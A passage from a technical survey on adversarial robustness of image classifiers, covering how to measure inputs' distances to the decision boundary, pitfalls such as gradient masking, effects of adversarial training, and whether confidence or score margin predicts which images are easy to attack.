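| DeepFool | L2, with versions for other norms | about 60 with ten classes |
| FAB | L1, L2 or L-infinity | about 300 for 100 rounds, multiplied by the number of restarts |
| Carlini–Wagner | L2, with versions for L-infinity and pixel count | up to 400,000 per wrong class |
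| PGD with a search over ε | usually L-infinity or L2 | 2,000 for 100 steps at ten budgets |
| HopSkipJump | L2 or L-infinity | one forward pass per label |
| JSMA | pixel count | a few per step, plus the search over pairs |
| σ-zero | number of altered values | 2,000 for 1,000 iterations |

### How a measurement goes wrong

An attack can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it, so averaging over many images doesn't cancel out the errors. A poor attack makes every group of images look too robust. If it fails more often on one group than another, it can also make the groups appear to differ when they are equally close to the boundary.

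The simplest cause of an overestimated distance is stopping the attack too early. When Cinà and colleagues cut the number of iterations from 1,000 to 100, σ-zero still found a successful perturbation for every image, but other attacks often found none. An experimenter using one of those attacks with 100 iterations would have recorded an infinite distance for images that σ-zero could make the model misclassify.

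Another cause is gradient masking, where a network's gradients give an attack little useful direction even though successful perturbations exist nearby. This happens with defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, then removes the division after training. The distilled network's logits are therefore very large. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Softmax turned these into probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounded the gradients to zero.

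Distillation reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits, still succeeded on every image. The average L2 distance for the easiest wrong class rose from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. Attacks therefore needed somewhat larger perturbations after distillation, but most of the apparent protection came from the earlier attacks failing to make any initial progress.

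The same flattening affects ordinary networks, and it affects confidently classified inputs most, as Biggio and colleagues found with their malware detectors. An attack that follows the confidence may therefore change the label of a borderline image quickly but stall on a confidently classified one that is just as close to the boundary. The results would then seem to confirm that confidently classified images are more robust, even if they were not.

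This problem can affect attacks that use a probability-based loss even when they succeed. Carlini and Wagner measured the slope of one such loss at about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large for the rest of it. Replacing their logit-based loss with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, raised the average L2 distance on MNIST from 1.94 to 2.46. FAB also uses differences between logits, and Croce and Hein proved that multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change FAB's result.

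Gradients can also be large but point the wrong way. Brendel and colleagues reasoned that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary, so their attack stays there. On an MNIST network adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, the Carlini–Wagner attack gave a median L2 distance of 3.24 and their own attack gave 1.15, even though they had tried up to 96 settings of the Carlini–Wagner attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the medians were almost the same, 0.75 and 0.72. An attack that estimates the distance well on one network may therefore greatly overestimate it on another.

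The measured distance can depend as much on the software as on the attack method. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best results from a large collection of attacks. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Many libraries also return the perturbation from the attack's last step, even if an earlier step found a smaller one.

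### Keeping the smallest perturbation

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on an image's distance to the boundary, so the smallest bound is the best estimate. It has to be found separately for each image, because the attack that is best on average may not be best for every image. Suppose one attack gives distances of 0.30 for image A and 0.25 for image B, and another gives 0.18 and 0.24. B appears closer to the boundary if only the first attack is used, but A appears closer when the smallest distance for each image is used (0.18 for A and 0.24 for B).

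Scionis and colleagues take the smallest distance found by a pool of minimum-norm attacks. They vary the attacks with random restarts and by aiming runs at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A run aimed at one class still counts if it ends in another wrong class, because any wrong label shows that a boundary lies within the distance the run moved the input. Their combined attacks use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image, and the results improve with more passes.

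Even the smallest perturbation the attacks find is only an upper bound on the input's boundary distance, and all the gradient-based attacks could miss the same nearby boundary. A label-only attack is a useful check because it doesn't use gradients, so flat or misleading ones cannot affect it. If it finds a smaller perturbation than the gradient-based attacks, their measurements are too large.

### Why distances are more reliable near the boundary

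Brau and colleagues showed that a simple estimate has a limited error for inputs close enough to the boundary. The estimate, t(x), is the distance from the input to the boundary along the straight line given by the gradient at x. It can't be smaller than the true distance d(x). For any number ρ between √2 and 2, they proved that there is some radius around the boundary within which

t(x)/ρ < d(x) ≤ t(x).

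The estimate gives both a lower and an upper bound on the true distance. If t is 0.20 and ρ is 1.46, for example, the true distance is between 0.137 and 0.20.

The proof relies on two properties of a smooth boundary. When the input is close to the boundary, the gradient at the input points in almost the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point, which is the direction of the shortest route. A small enough piece of the boundary is also almost flat, so a line that starts in nearly the right direction crosses it after little more than the shortest distance. When the input is farther away, the gradient may point in quite a different direction, and the boundary can curve away from the line.

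The guaranteed radius grows with the size of the gradient and shrinks with how quickly the gradient changes. In a linear classifier, the gradient never changes, so the radius is unlimited. The radius is hard to calculate for a real network, so Brau and colleagues estimated it from test images by finding the smallest distance at which the inequality failed. The table gives their results for the L2 norm with ρ at about 1.46. The reference distances come from a penalty attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's.

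| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reference distance | 1.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 2.62 |
| Average distance along the gradient | 1.65 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 3.67 |
| Estimated radius | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The radius was about a fifth to just under half of the average distance, so the bound applied only to images unusually close to the boundary. Over all CIFAR-10 images, the average estimate was more than twice the average reference distance.

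Brau and colleagues also attacked images within the estimated radius, using perturbations no larger than t/ρ. These attacks should all have failed, and they did on MNIST and the traffic signs. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 they occasionally succeeded, so the estimated radius was slightly too large and the lower bound is not a strict guarantee in practice. The theorem also assumes a smooth network, but ReLU networks have sharp bends. The reference distances are upper bounds, and if they are too large for the more distant images, the true error of the gradient estimate is even larger there.

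A simple estimate is therefore fairly accurate for borderline inputs but may be much too large for distant ones, which exaggerates the gap between the two. If the true distances are 0.1 and 0.5 and the estimates are 0.11 and 1.1, the inputs are still in the correct order, but the second appears to be ten times as far from the boundary as the first, when it is actually five times as far.

### A protocol for comparing two groups

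To test whether a network's low-confidence images are closer to the boundary than its high-confidence ones, an experimenter could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the images before attacking them.** Keep only those that the network classifies correctly, rank them by confidence, and take the lowest and highest fifths within each class, so that both groups contain the same mix of classes.
2. **Fix the norm and the pixel scale.** Use the same limits on pixel values for both groups.
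3. **Run at least two different minimum-norm attacks that use logits.** FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack would suit the L2 norm. Give every image the same number of steps and restarts.
4. **Keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image.** Run the network on the altered image to confirm that the label has changed.
5. **Double the number of steps.** If the distances for the high-confidence group fall noticeably, the search was too short, and the gap between the groups is probably exaggerated.
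6. **Run a label-only attack on a sample from each group.** If it finds smaller perturbations, suspect gradient masking and change the gradient-based attacks.
7. **Compare medians and full distributions.** Count a failed attack as an infinite distance. Leaving failures out would remove the images that were hardest to attack and make their group look less robust.
8. **Add lower bounds if the network is small enough to verify.** A low-confidence image is certainly closer than a high-confidence one if its upper bound is below the other image's lower bound.

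## How much inputs differ in their distance to the boundary

Even within one dataset, boundary distances can differ by a factor of ten or more. In the network that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained to tell ships from aeroplanes, one ship was 0.178 from its closest flip point, while another image was 2.14 away, 12 times as far. The network's input was 200 wavelet coefficients per image, so these are not distances in pixels. For the ship, an attack with a fixed L2 limit of 0.5 returned a perturbation of length 0.494, nearly three times as long as necessary. For the other image, the limit was too small for any attack to succeed, as it was for a large share of the training images.

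Estimating the distance by dividing the score margin by its slope would have hidden much of this variation. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the estimate was about half the distance that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found by searching for the boundary. For images farther away, it was sometimes as little as a twentieth of that distance.

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) tested whether the approximate distances of ordinary inputs to the boundary follow a normal distribution. The test found no clear departure from normality for 25 networks, but found one for another 9. A normal distribution can only approximate these distances, because they cannot be negative.

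### Standard and adversarially trained networks

Paiton and colleagues measured the L2 distance to the decision boundary for 100 CIFAR-10 images that a standard network and an adversarially trained network of the same design both classified correctly. They report the results as each network's accuracy at a given perturbation length. Dividing that accuracy by the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of the 100 images whose classification was not changed by any perturbation they found of that length.

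| L2 norm of the perturbation | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

An attacker with the usual L2 budget of 0.5 can change the standard network's label for all 100 images, including the ones it classifies most confidently. Confident images may still need larger perturbations than borderline ones, but the difference affects whether an attack succeeds only at much smaller budgets. At a budget of 0.1, the attacker can change the label for 46 of the 100 images.

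For the adversarially trained network, the usual perturbation budget falls within the range of distances, so whether an attack can succeed on an image depends on that image's distance to the boundary. But the two networks' distances overlap. Five images were within 0.1 of the adversarially trained network's boundary. They were closer to it than 54 images were to the standard network's boundary.

All these distances are upper bounds, so a better attack could not change the finding that all 100 images lie within 0.5 of the standard network's boundary. It might, however, reduce the number of images that survive in the other network below 72.

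*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in the L-infinity norm. The table shows the accuracy of the paper's two CIFAR-10 networks under a 100-step PGD attack, with a dash where the paper gives no figure.

| Budget | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 1/255 | 66.5% | – |
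| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |
| 32/255 | – | 1.4% |

On a robustness–perturbation curve, the standard network's accuracy would fall almost to zero between one and three grey levels, well below the usual budget of eight. The adversarially trained network loses most of its accuracy between 8 and 16 grey levels. Each attack aimed at a particular wrong class, so an untargeted attack might have flipped more images.

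The same pattern appears on MNIST with larger perturbations. Paiton and colleagues report that perturbations of L2 norm 2 reduced accuracy to 1.8% for a standard network and 69% for an adversarially trained one. At a norm of 4, both networks had accuracy below 1%.

Adversarial training seems to make the distances both larger and more spread out. Crawford and colleagues also searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled a network when the attack followed the gradients of several separately trained copies. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 norm was 0.38 (± 0.21) for the standard network and 1.61 (± 0.81) for the adversarially trained one, so both the average and the spread were about four times as large. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the average rose only from 0.65 to 1.03 and the spread from 0.44 to 0.64. These perturbations are longer than the boundary distances because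 the attack did not follow the target network's own gradients.

The variation also affects training. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that a training budget of eight grey levels on CIFAR-10 was too large for some images, which reduced accuracy, and too small for others, which reduced robustness. It proposes giving each training image its own budget.

### How the distances change during training

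Training is partly responsible for the short distances in standard networks. Mickisch and colleagues tracked a Fashion-MNIST network during training and found that the average distance to the boundary was still falling in the late rounds, when accuracy was barely changing. The average distance was about the same for test images as for training images.

They considered two explanations for the shrinking distances and found evidence against both. Overfitting would normally raise the error rate on new images, but that rate was still falling while the distances shrank. The network might also have been too small to combine accuracy with large distances, but the same design kept much larger distances when they replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial examples. With this training, the average distance fell only slightly on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the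 average L2 distance was nearly twice that of a network with standard training. The adversarial examples came from a PGD attack, which usually limits the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, so the benefit seems to have carried over to the L2 norm.

These measurements come from DeepFool, which often overshoots the boundary, and Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking them with other attacks. They also leave their CIFAR-10 results for a later version of the paper. But Paiton and colleagues, who used a different search method on CIFAR-10, also found that training matters most. With standard training, their two networks had similar distances to the boundary, even though one was much larger. The larger network had greater distances only after adversarial training, and that difference was small compared with the effect of the training itself.

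### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary in a series of directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones. In the standard network, the boundary was close in many of these directions. Even in the tenth, it was within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images and within 0.5 for all of them.

In the adversarially trained network, 28 images had a boundary within 0.5 in the best direction, 7 in the second direction, and 4 in the tenth. Within a distance of 1, 60 images had a boundary in the best direction and 19 in the tenth.

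Successful perturbations are not necessarily rare around those 28 images. If a boundary is perfectly flat, every direction at right angles to the shortest route runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it, but an attacker could succeed by moving in any direction close enough to the shortest route. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, which could explain at least part of the drop after the first direction.

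### How the choice of images changes the results

Most attack studies on ImageNet use only a sample of the images, often 1,000. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues tested how much the results depend on which images researchers choose (*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, 2021). They used the 19,025 validation images that seven networks, including two vision transformers, all classified correctly. They altered each image to fool each network in turn and checked whether the altered image also fooled the other six, which gives 42 pairs of networks per image.

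Averaged over three attacks, 1,743 images fooled the second network in more than 25 of the 42 pairs, while 585 did so in fewer than 5. The images that succeeded more often also tended to need smaller perturbations. (Raina and Gales look for similarly attackable samples among texts.)

Ozbulak and colleagues then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images. The lowest and highest samples differed by up to 12.5 percentage points in success rate, 1.01 in average L2 norm, and 0.03 (about eight grey levels) in average L-infinity norm. They did not count altered pixels, so the experiment does not show how the choice of images affects L0 results.

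Chance can explain part of the difference in success rates. If an attack succeeds on 30% of images overall, the highest and lowest success rates among 10,000 random samples of this size would differ by about 11 points by chance alone. A typical sample's rate would be within 3 points of 30%.

Comparing particular groups of images gives stronger evidence. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked images by the ratio of the second-highest softmax probability to the highest. The table compares the 10% of images with the lowest ratios, where the top class is well ahead, with the 10% with the highest ratios, where the top two classes are close. The attack was PGD with a limit of 38 grey levels. The altered images for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, came from an attack on another convolutional network, and those for ViT-B, a vision transformer, came from an attack on a larger vision transformer.

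| | Clear winner | All images | Close runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: success rate | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50: average L2 norm | 8.01 | 6.97 | 5.54 |
| ResNet-50: average L-infinity norm | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B: success rate | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B: average L2 norm | 7.71 | 6.93 | 5.21 |
| ViT-B: average L-infinity norm | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The average sizes include only successful attacks. For ResNet-50, that leaves out about 93% of the images with a clear winner and 31% of those with a close runner-up, so the real difference in size is probably larger than the table shows. The sizes are also much larger than the distances to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 distance on ImageNet was 0.32, but they attacked the network directly. The perturbations in the table were computed for another network.

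About half of the images, 9,615, changed label in at least one network when Ozbulak and colleagues only added random noise or shifted the brightness, again by at most 38 grey levels. Adversarial examples made from these images fooled other networks far more often than those made from the rest.

### The argument from high dimension

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, suggest a geometric reason why almost every input can be close to an error. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric 500-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet when they searched along the inner sphere from randomly chosen points, they found misclassified points at an average L2 distance of only 0.18. By comparison,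 the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They proved that any classifier with errors on the inner sphere faces a limit of this kind. If it labels a share p of the sphere correctly, with p at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. The proof has three steps.

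1. Among all error regions that cover the same share of the sphere, the one farthest from a random point on average is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. This is a known result in geometry.
2. In many dimensions, almost the whole sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point serves as the pole. A random point's height above or below the equator is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√n.
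3. A cap that covers a share 1 − p of the sphere therefore has to start at a height of only about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, and that is roughly its average distance from a random point.

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling the limit would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. A straight line from a correctly classified point to an error must cross the decision boundary, so the boundary is at least as close as the error.

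Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and the networks' average distances to the boundary were all close to the limit. So a classifier on these spheres can become much more robust only by becoming much more accurate.

The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere, which is not true of images. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a counterexample. They defined a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of MNIST digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the region is 6.59. For a network they trained, the error rate was 0.7% and the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3, so the error rate does not explain why the errors were so close.

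Later work estimated the limit from the images themselves. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that, in most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best trained networks were far less robust than the limit allowed. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found an even larger gap. For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, it calculated that the best possible classifier might fail on as few as 6.3% of images, compared with 18.1% in the earlier paper. It concluded that this geometric effect is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

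The 2021 paper acknowledges that a classifier reaching such a limit may be impossible to learn from data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that these limits ignore the images' labels and so do not describe what a realistic classifier could achieve. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that the sphere argument probably cannot explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

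Adversarial training provides more direct evidence against the argument as an explanation for image classifiers. Paiton and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network that misclassified 9% of unaltered images, compared with 5% for the standard network, yet its boundary distances were several times as large. The standard network therefore could not have been close to a limit set by its error rate.

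The argument also does little to explain differences between inputs. Gilmer and colleagues found that distances on the spheres clustered tightly around their average. Even if a similar limit held for images, it would not explain why one image is 12 times as far from the boundary as another.

### What the near inputs have in common

An image's distance to the boundary depends partly on the image itself. Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks from five random starting points and measured one digit's distance to the boundary in each. That distance varied less across the five networks than it did across different digits within a single network. The images that Ozbulak and colleagues found fragile were also fragile across networks of very different designs.

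Images that a network repeatedly misclassifies are one such group. Mickisch and colleagues found that most images misclassified in one round of training had also been misclassified in the previous round, and that these images were close to the boundary throughout training. They may be unusual examples of their class, but neither this experiment nor the one on ImageNet measured how typical each image was.

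Similar classes probably also contribute. Ozbulak and colleagues noticed that many altered images were classified as a closely related category, such as another breed of brown dog. ImageNet has many such categories, so an image of a dog may have several boundaries nearby.

Adversarial training seems to weaken the link between what an image resembles and which wrong classes are nearest to it. For each class, Paiton and colleagues measured how evenly the nearby boundaries were divided among the wrong classes on the other side. In the standard network, the wrong classes near cars were the least varied. After adversarial training, the mix became more even for eight of the ten classes, and for six of ten in the larger design.

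Another possible cause is that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can erase or replace. Crawford and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment that shows how useful these features are. They altered CIFAR-10 images so that a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that real members of those classes share.

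But some adversarial examples are what Crawford and colleagues call "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular trained network. To find them, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points. They measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output, then divided that by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means that it hardly changes their output.

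In the standard network, 64.3% of successful perturbations at 1/255 scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The images that flip at 1/255 are closest to the boundary, so many of them seem to be close to it because of a quirk of that network. The decline at larger budgets is harder to interpret, because the attack can use the extra budget to change more features even in an image it could already flip. This may also be why fragility carried over so well between the ImageNet networks, where the attacks could change each value by up to 38 grey levels.

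Results from sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to perform well even when its weights shift slightly, support the distinction. At 1/255, this training raised the standard network's accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of low-scoring perturbations from 64.3% to 27.8%. At 5/255, accuracy was still only 0.7%. The training therefore seems to have moved some of the nearest images slightly farther from the boundary, while leaving almost all images within the usual budget.

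In the adversarially trained network, bugs make up 36.6% of the successful perturbations at 8/255 by the same measure. Retraining that network from another starting point might therefore change which images pass the usual test. We can't tell from the scores how many would change, because a new copy could be fooled by a different perturbation of the same image.

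## Whether confidence predicts which inputs are easy to attack

Images that a network classifies with high confidence are, on average, farther from the decision boundary. Computing confidence takes a single forward pass, whereas measuring an image's distance to the boundary can take thousands. If confidence ranked images by distance, an experimenter could find the easiest ones to attack with very little computation. How well it predicts the distance of individual images depends on how the network was trained and on whether the experimenter is looking for the easiest images or the hardest.

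### Overconfidence near the boundary

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They ranked the images by the length of the perturbation that changed the network's answer, split them into ten equal groups, and computed each group's average confidence and accuracy. The three networks were trained in the standard way and had overall accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%.

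Confidence and accuracy both rose with distance from the boundary on all three datasets. But average confidence was higher than accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally widest among the images nearest the boundary. Misclassified images, which the ranking includes, could explain this pattern. They tend to lie near the boundary and often have high confidence, so they may lower the accuracy of the nearest groups more than the confidence.

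To measure the gap, Qin and colleagues used the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts images into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If 60 images out of 100 have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points. The error was close to zero for the images farthest from the boundary and generally grew as images got closer to it. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the group nearest the boundary was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting, but they did not test this.

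When the researchers trained each network five times, the predicted probabilities also varied most between runs for the images nearest the decision boundary, on all three datasets.

Qin and colleagues used the ranking to improve calibration. Normally the training target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Label smoothing replaces it with (1 − s) × target + s/Z, where Z is the number of classes. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. Their method divides the training images into groups by distance and gives each group its own s. If confidence exceeds accuracy among validation images at a similar distance, it lowers the target for the correct class in proportion to the gap. This improved calibration more than earlier forms of label smoothing.

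Confidence could not have sorted the training images for this purpose, because a network can fit its training data so closely that its confidence is near 100% on almost every image. Distances to the decision boundary, measured on a separately trained network of the same design, worked well enough, so the ranking must carry over to some extent from one trained copy to another.

### Finding the easiest and the hardest images

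Group averages can rise steadily even if confidence is a poor guide to any single image. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tested confidence as a detector. They called an image attackable if the smallest successful perturbation they found was below a strict threshold, and robust if it was above a much higher one. Images in between counted as neither. For the single-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, the thresholds were L-infinity norms of 0.05 and 0.39.

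The target was a standard network for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Raina and Gales compared three ways of finding its attackable and robust images:

- the target's own confidence,
- the average confidence of three networks of other designs, and
- a detector trained on the features that those three networks extract from an image.

Raina and Gales trained the detector on 10,000 images for which they had measured the perturbation sizes on the three networks. They used neither the target nor the test images in training.

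They scored each method by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged images that belong to the category, with recall, the share of the category that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives the score at the best cut-off. An image is universally robust if it is robust for all four networks.

| Images to find | Target's confidence | Other networks' confidence | Trained detector |
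|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Universally robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Universally robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

The F1 score of 0.69 is weak evidence that confidence predicts which images are attackable, because F1 depends heavily on how common a category is. Flagging every image as attackable gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of images that are attackable, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If 52% of the CIFAR-10 images were attackable, flagging every image would score 0.68.

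Comparing methods within the same row is more informative. On CIFAR-100, the detector was far better than confidence at finding universally robust images. These made up at most 1.3% of the images, because the best cut-off can never score lower than flagging everything, and the lowest score in that row was 0.026 before rounding. The detector's score of 0.57 shows that the networks' features contained information about these images that confidence did not capture. On CIFAR-10, though, confidence was slightly better than the detector at finding images that were robust for the target.

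Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate substitute for distance to the boundary, but their own measure of distance is also rough. A threshold of 0.39 is about 99 grey levels, while Carlini and Wagner's average distance on CIFAR-10 was about two levels. The single-step attack can fail at any budget, so many of the "robust" images were probably much closer to a boundary that the attack missed. With PGD, Raina and Gales lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. The detector's score for universally robust images on CIFAR-100 then fell from 0.57 to 0.23, and confidence scored below 0.01.

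The choice of attack affected the order of the images less than it affected the thresholds. Raina and Gales ranked the images by perturbation size under the single-step attack and under five others, including the Carlini–Wagner attack and JSMA. The rank correlations with the single-step attack were between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 would mean the same order. A crude attack can therefore rank images reasonably well overall, even if its distances are far too large. But two rankings can be highly correlated overall and still differ on which images belong in a category as small as 1% of the total.

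### Images closer than their confidence suggests

If two images have the same confidence but one flips much more easily, the difference may be useful. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti used it to search for a classifier's high-confidence errors. They used a label-only attack to find a small perturbation for each image and measured its size as the average change per pixel. They then fitted a smooth curve to predict this size from the confidence. An image's "adversarial distance" is the actual size minus the predicted size, so a strongly negative value means the image flips unusually easily for its confidence. A person then checks the images with the lowest values first.

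They tested the search on three two-class tasks, and built a different flaw into each:

- **Cats and dogs.** The training set contained no black cats.
- **Male and female faces.** The network trained on colour photographs but the test photographs were grey, which cut its accuracy from 98% to 81%.
- **Shoes and other footwear.** The researchers trained the network for three times as long as necessary, so that it overfitted.

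They also adjusted the confidences by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a validation set.

A search that picks images with low confidence should be expected to find many errors. The researchers therefore divided the number of errors found by the number that the confidences implied, which is the sum of (1 − confidence) over the checked images. Ten images with a confidence of 90% imply one error, so finding four would give a ratio of 4. They repeated each search 1,000 times, each time on a random set of 2,000 images with confidences above 65%.

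On the cats and dogs, the new search had a ratio of about 4 after 20 images and still above 2 after 50. The ratio was close to 1 for random selection, selection by lowest confidence and two earlier search methods. Choosing the least confident images found more errors in total, but about as many as would be expected from their confidences. The new search checked images with about the same confidences as random selection and found more errors among them. The first errors it found were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which the network classified as cats.

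The ratio was also highest for this search on the other two tasks. But on the faces, even the other methods found nearly twice as many errors as expected, because the network was overconfident about grey photographs in general. On all three tasks, the ratio fell as the search continued, so the excess errors were concentrated among the images with the most unusually short distances.

Bennette and colleagues showed that distance to the decision boundary provides information about a model's mistakes that confidence does not. It is less clear whether the misclassified images are also easy to attack, because with only two classes, any perturbation that changes the prediction for a misclassified image corrects it.

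### Score margins after adversarial training

The three experiments above used networks without adversarial training, for which a perturbation within the usual budget can change the classification of almost every image. Ngnawé and colleagues studied 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, where such a perturbation works on only some images. They used the score margin instead of the confidence, and measured how close each network came to margin consistency, which means that ranking images by score margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary.

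They prove that this property is exactly what a detector needs. Suppose a network is margin-consistent, and take any budget ε and any finite set of images. Among the images whose distance from the decision boundary is at most ε, find the farthest one and use its score margin as the cut-off. Every image within ε of the boundary has a margin at or below the cut-off, and every other image has a margin above it, so the cut-off separates the two groups perfectly.

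If the network is not margin-consistent, there are two images, A and B, where A's margin is smaller than or equal to B's but A is farther from the boundary. If an attacker's budget equals B's distance from the boundary, the attacker can flip B but not A. Any cut-off that flags B also flags A, so no cut-off flags exactly the images the attacker can flip with that budget.

Real networks meet the condition only partly, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how closely the two rankings agree with Kendall's τ. Take every pair of images, and count how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order and how many they put in opposite orders. Then

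τ = (same order − opposite order) / (number of pairs).

If there are no ties, the two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the same order. That is 92.5% of pairs for a τ of 0.85 and 64% for a τ of 0.28, compared with 50% for guessing.

They measured distances in the L-infinity norm by running FAB on all 10,000 test images. As a check, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary, and compared it with the robust accuracy from AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

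The table shows how well the score margin ranked the images and how well it detected those within 8/255 of the boundary (the budget). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen image within the budget has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen image outside it. The last column gives the share of images outside the budget that the cut-off wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of those within it.

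| Networks | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93% to 98% | 13% to 33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94% to 98% | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10 network "DI0" | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 network "XU80" | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |

For 30 of the 32 networks, the score margin predicted well which images an attacker could flip, but catching nearly all the vulnerable images meant also flagging between an eighth and a third of the others. AUROC looks better than τ partly because it ignores pairs of images on the same side of the budget, many of which are at similar distances.

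The result was much the same in other settings. For ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 perturbations, τ was between 0.66 and 0.80. For five ImageNet networks, tested on 1,000 images, it was between 0.63 and 0.78.

Each network needs its own cut-off. To catch 95% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, the cut-off had to be 1.2 for one network and 11.0 for another. The method reduces the number of attacks, but finding the cut-off still requires attacking at least some images to measure their distances.

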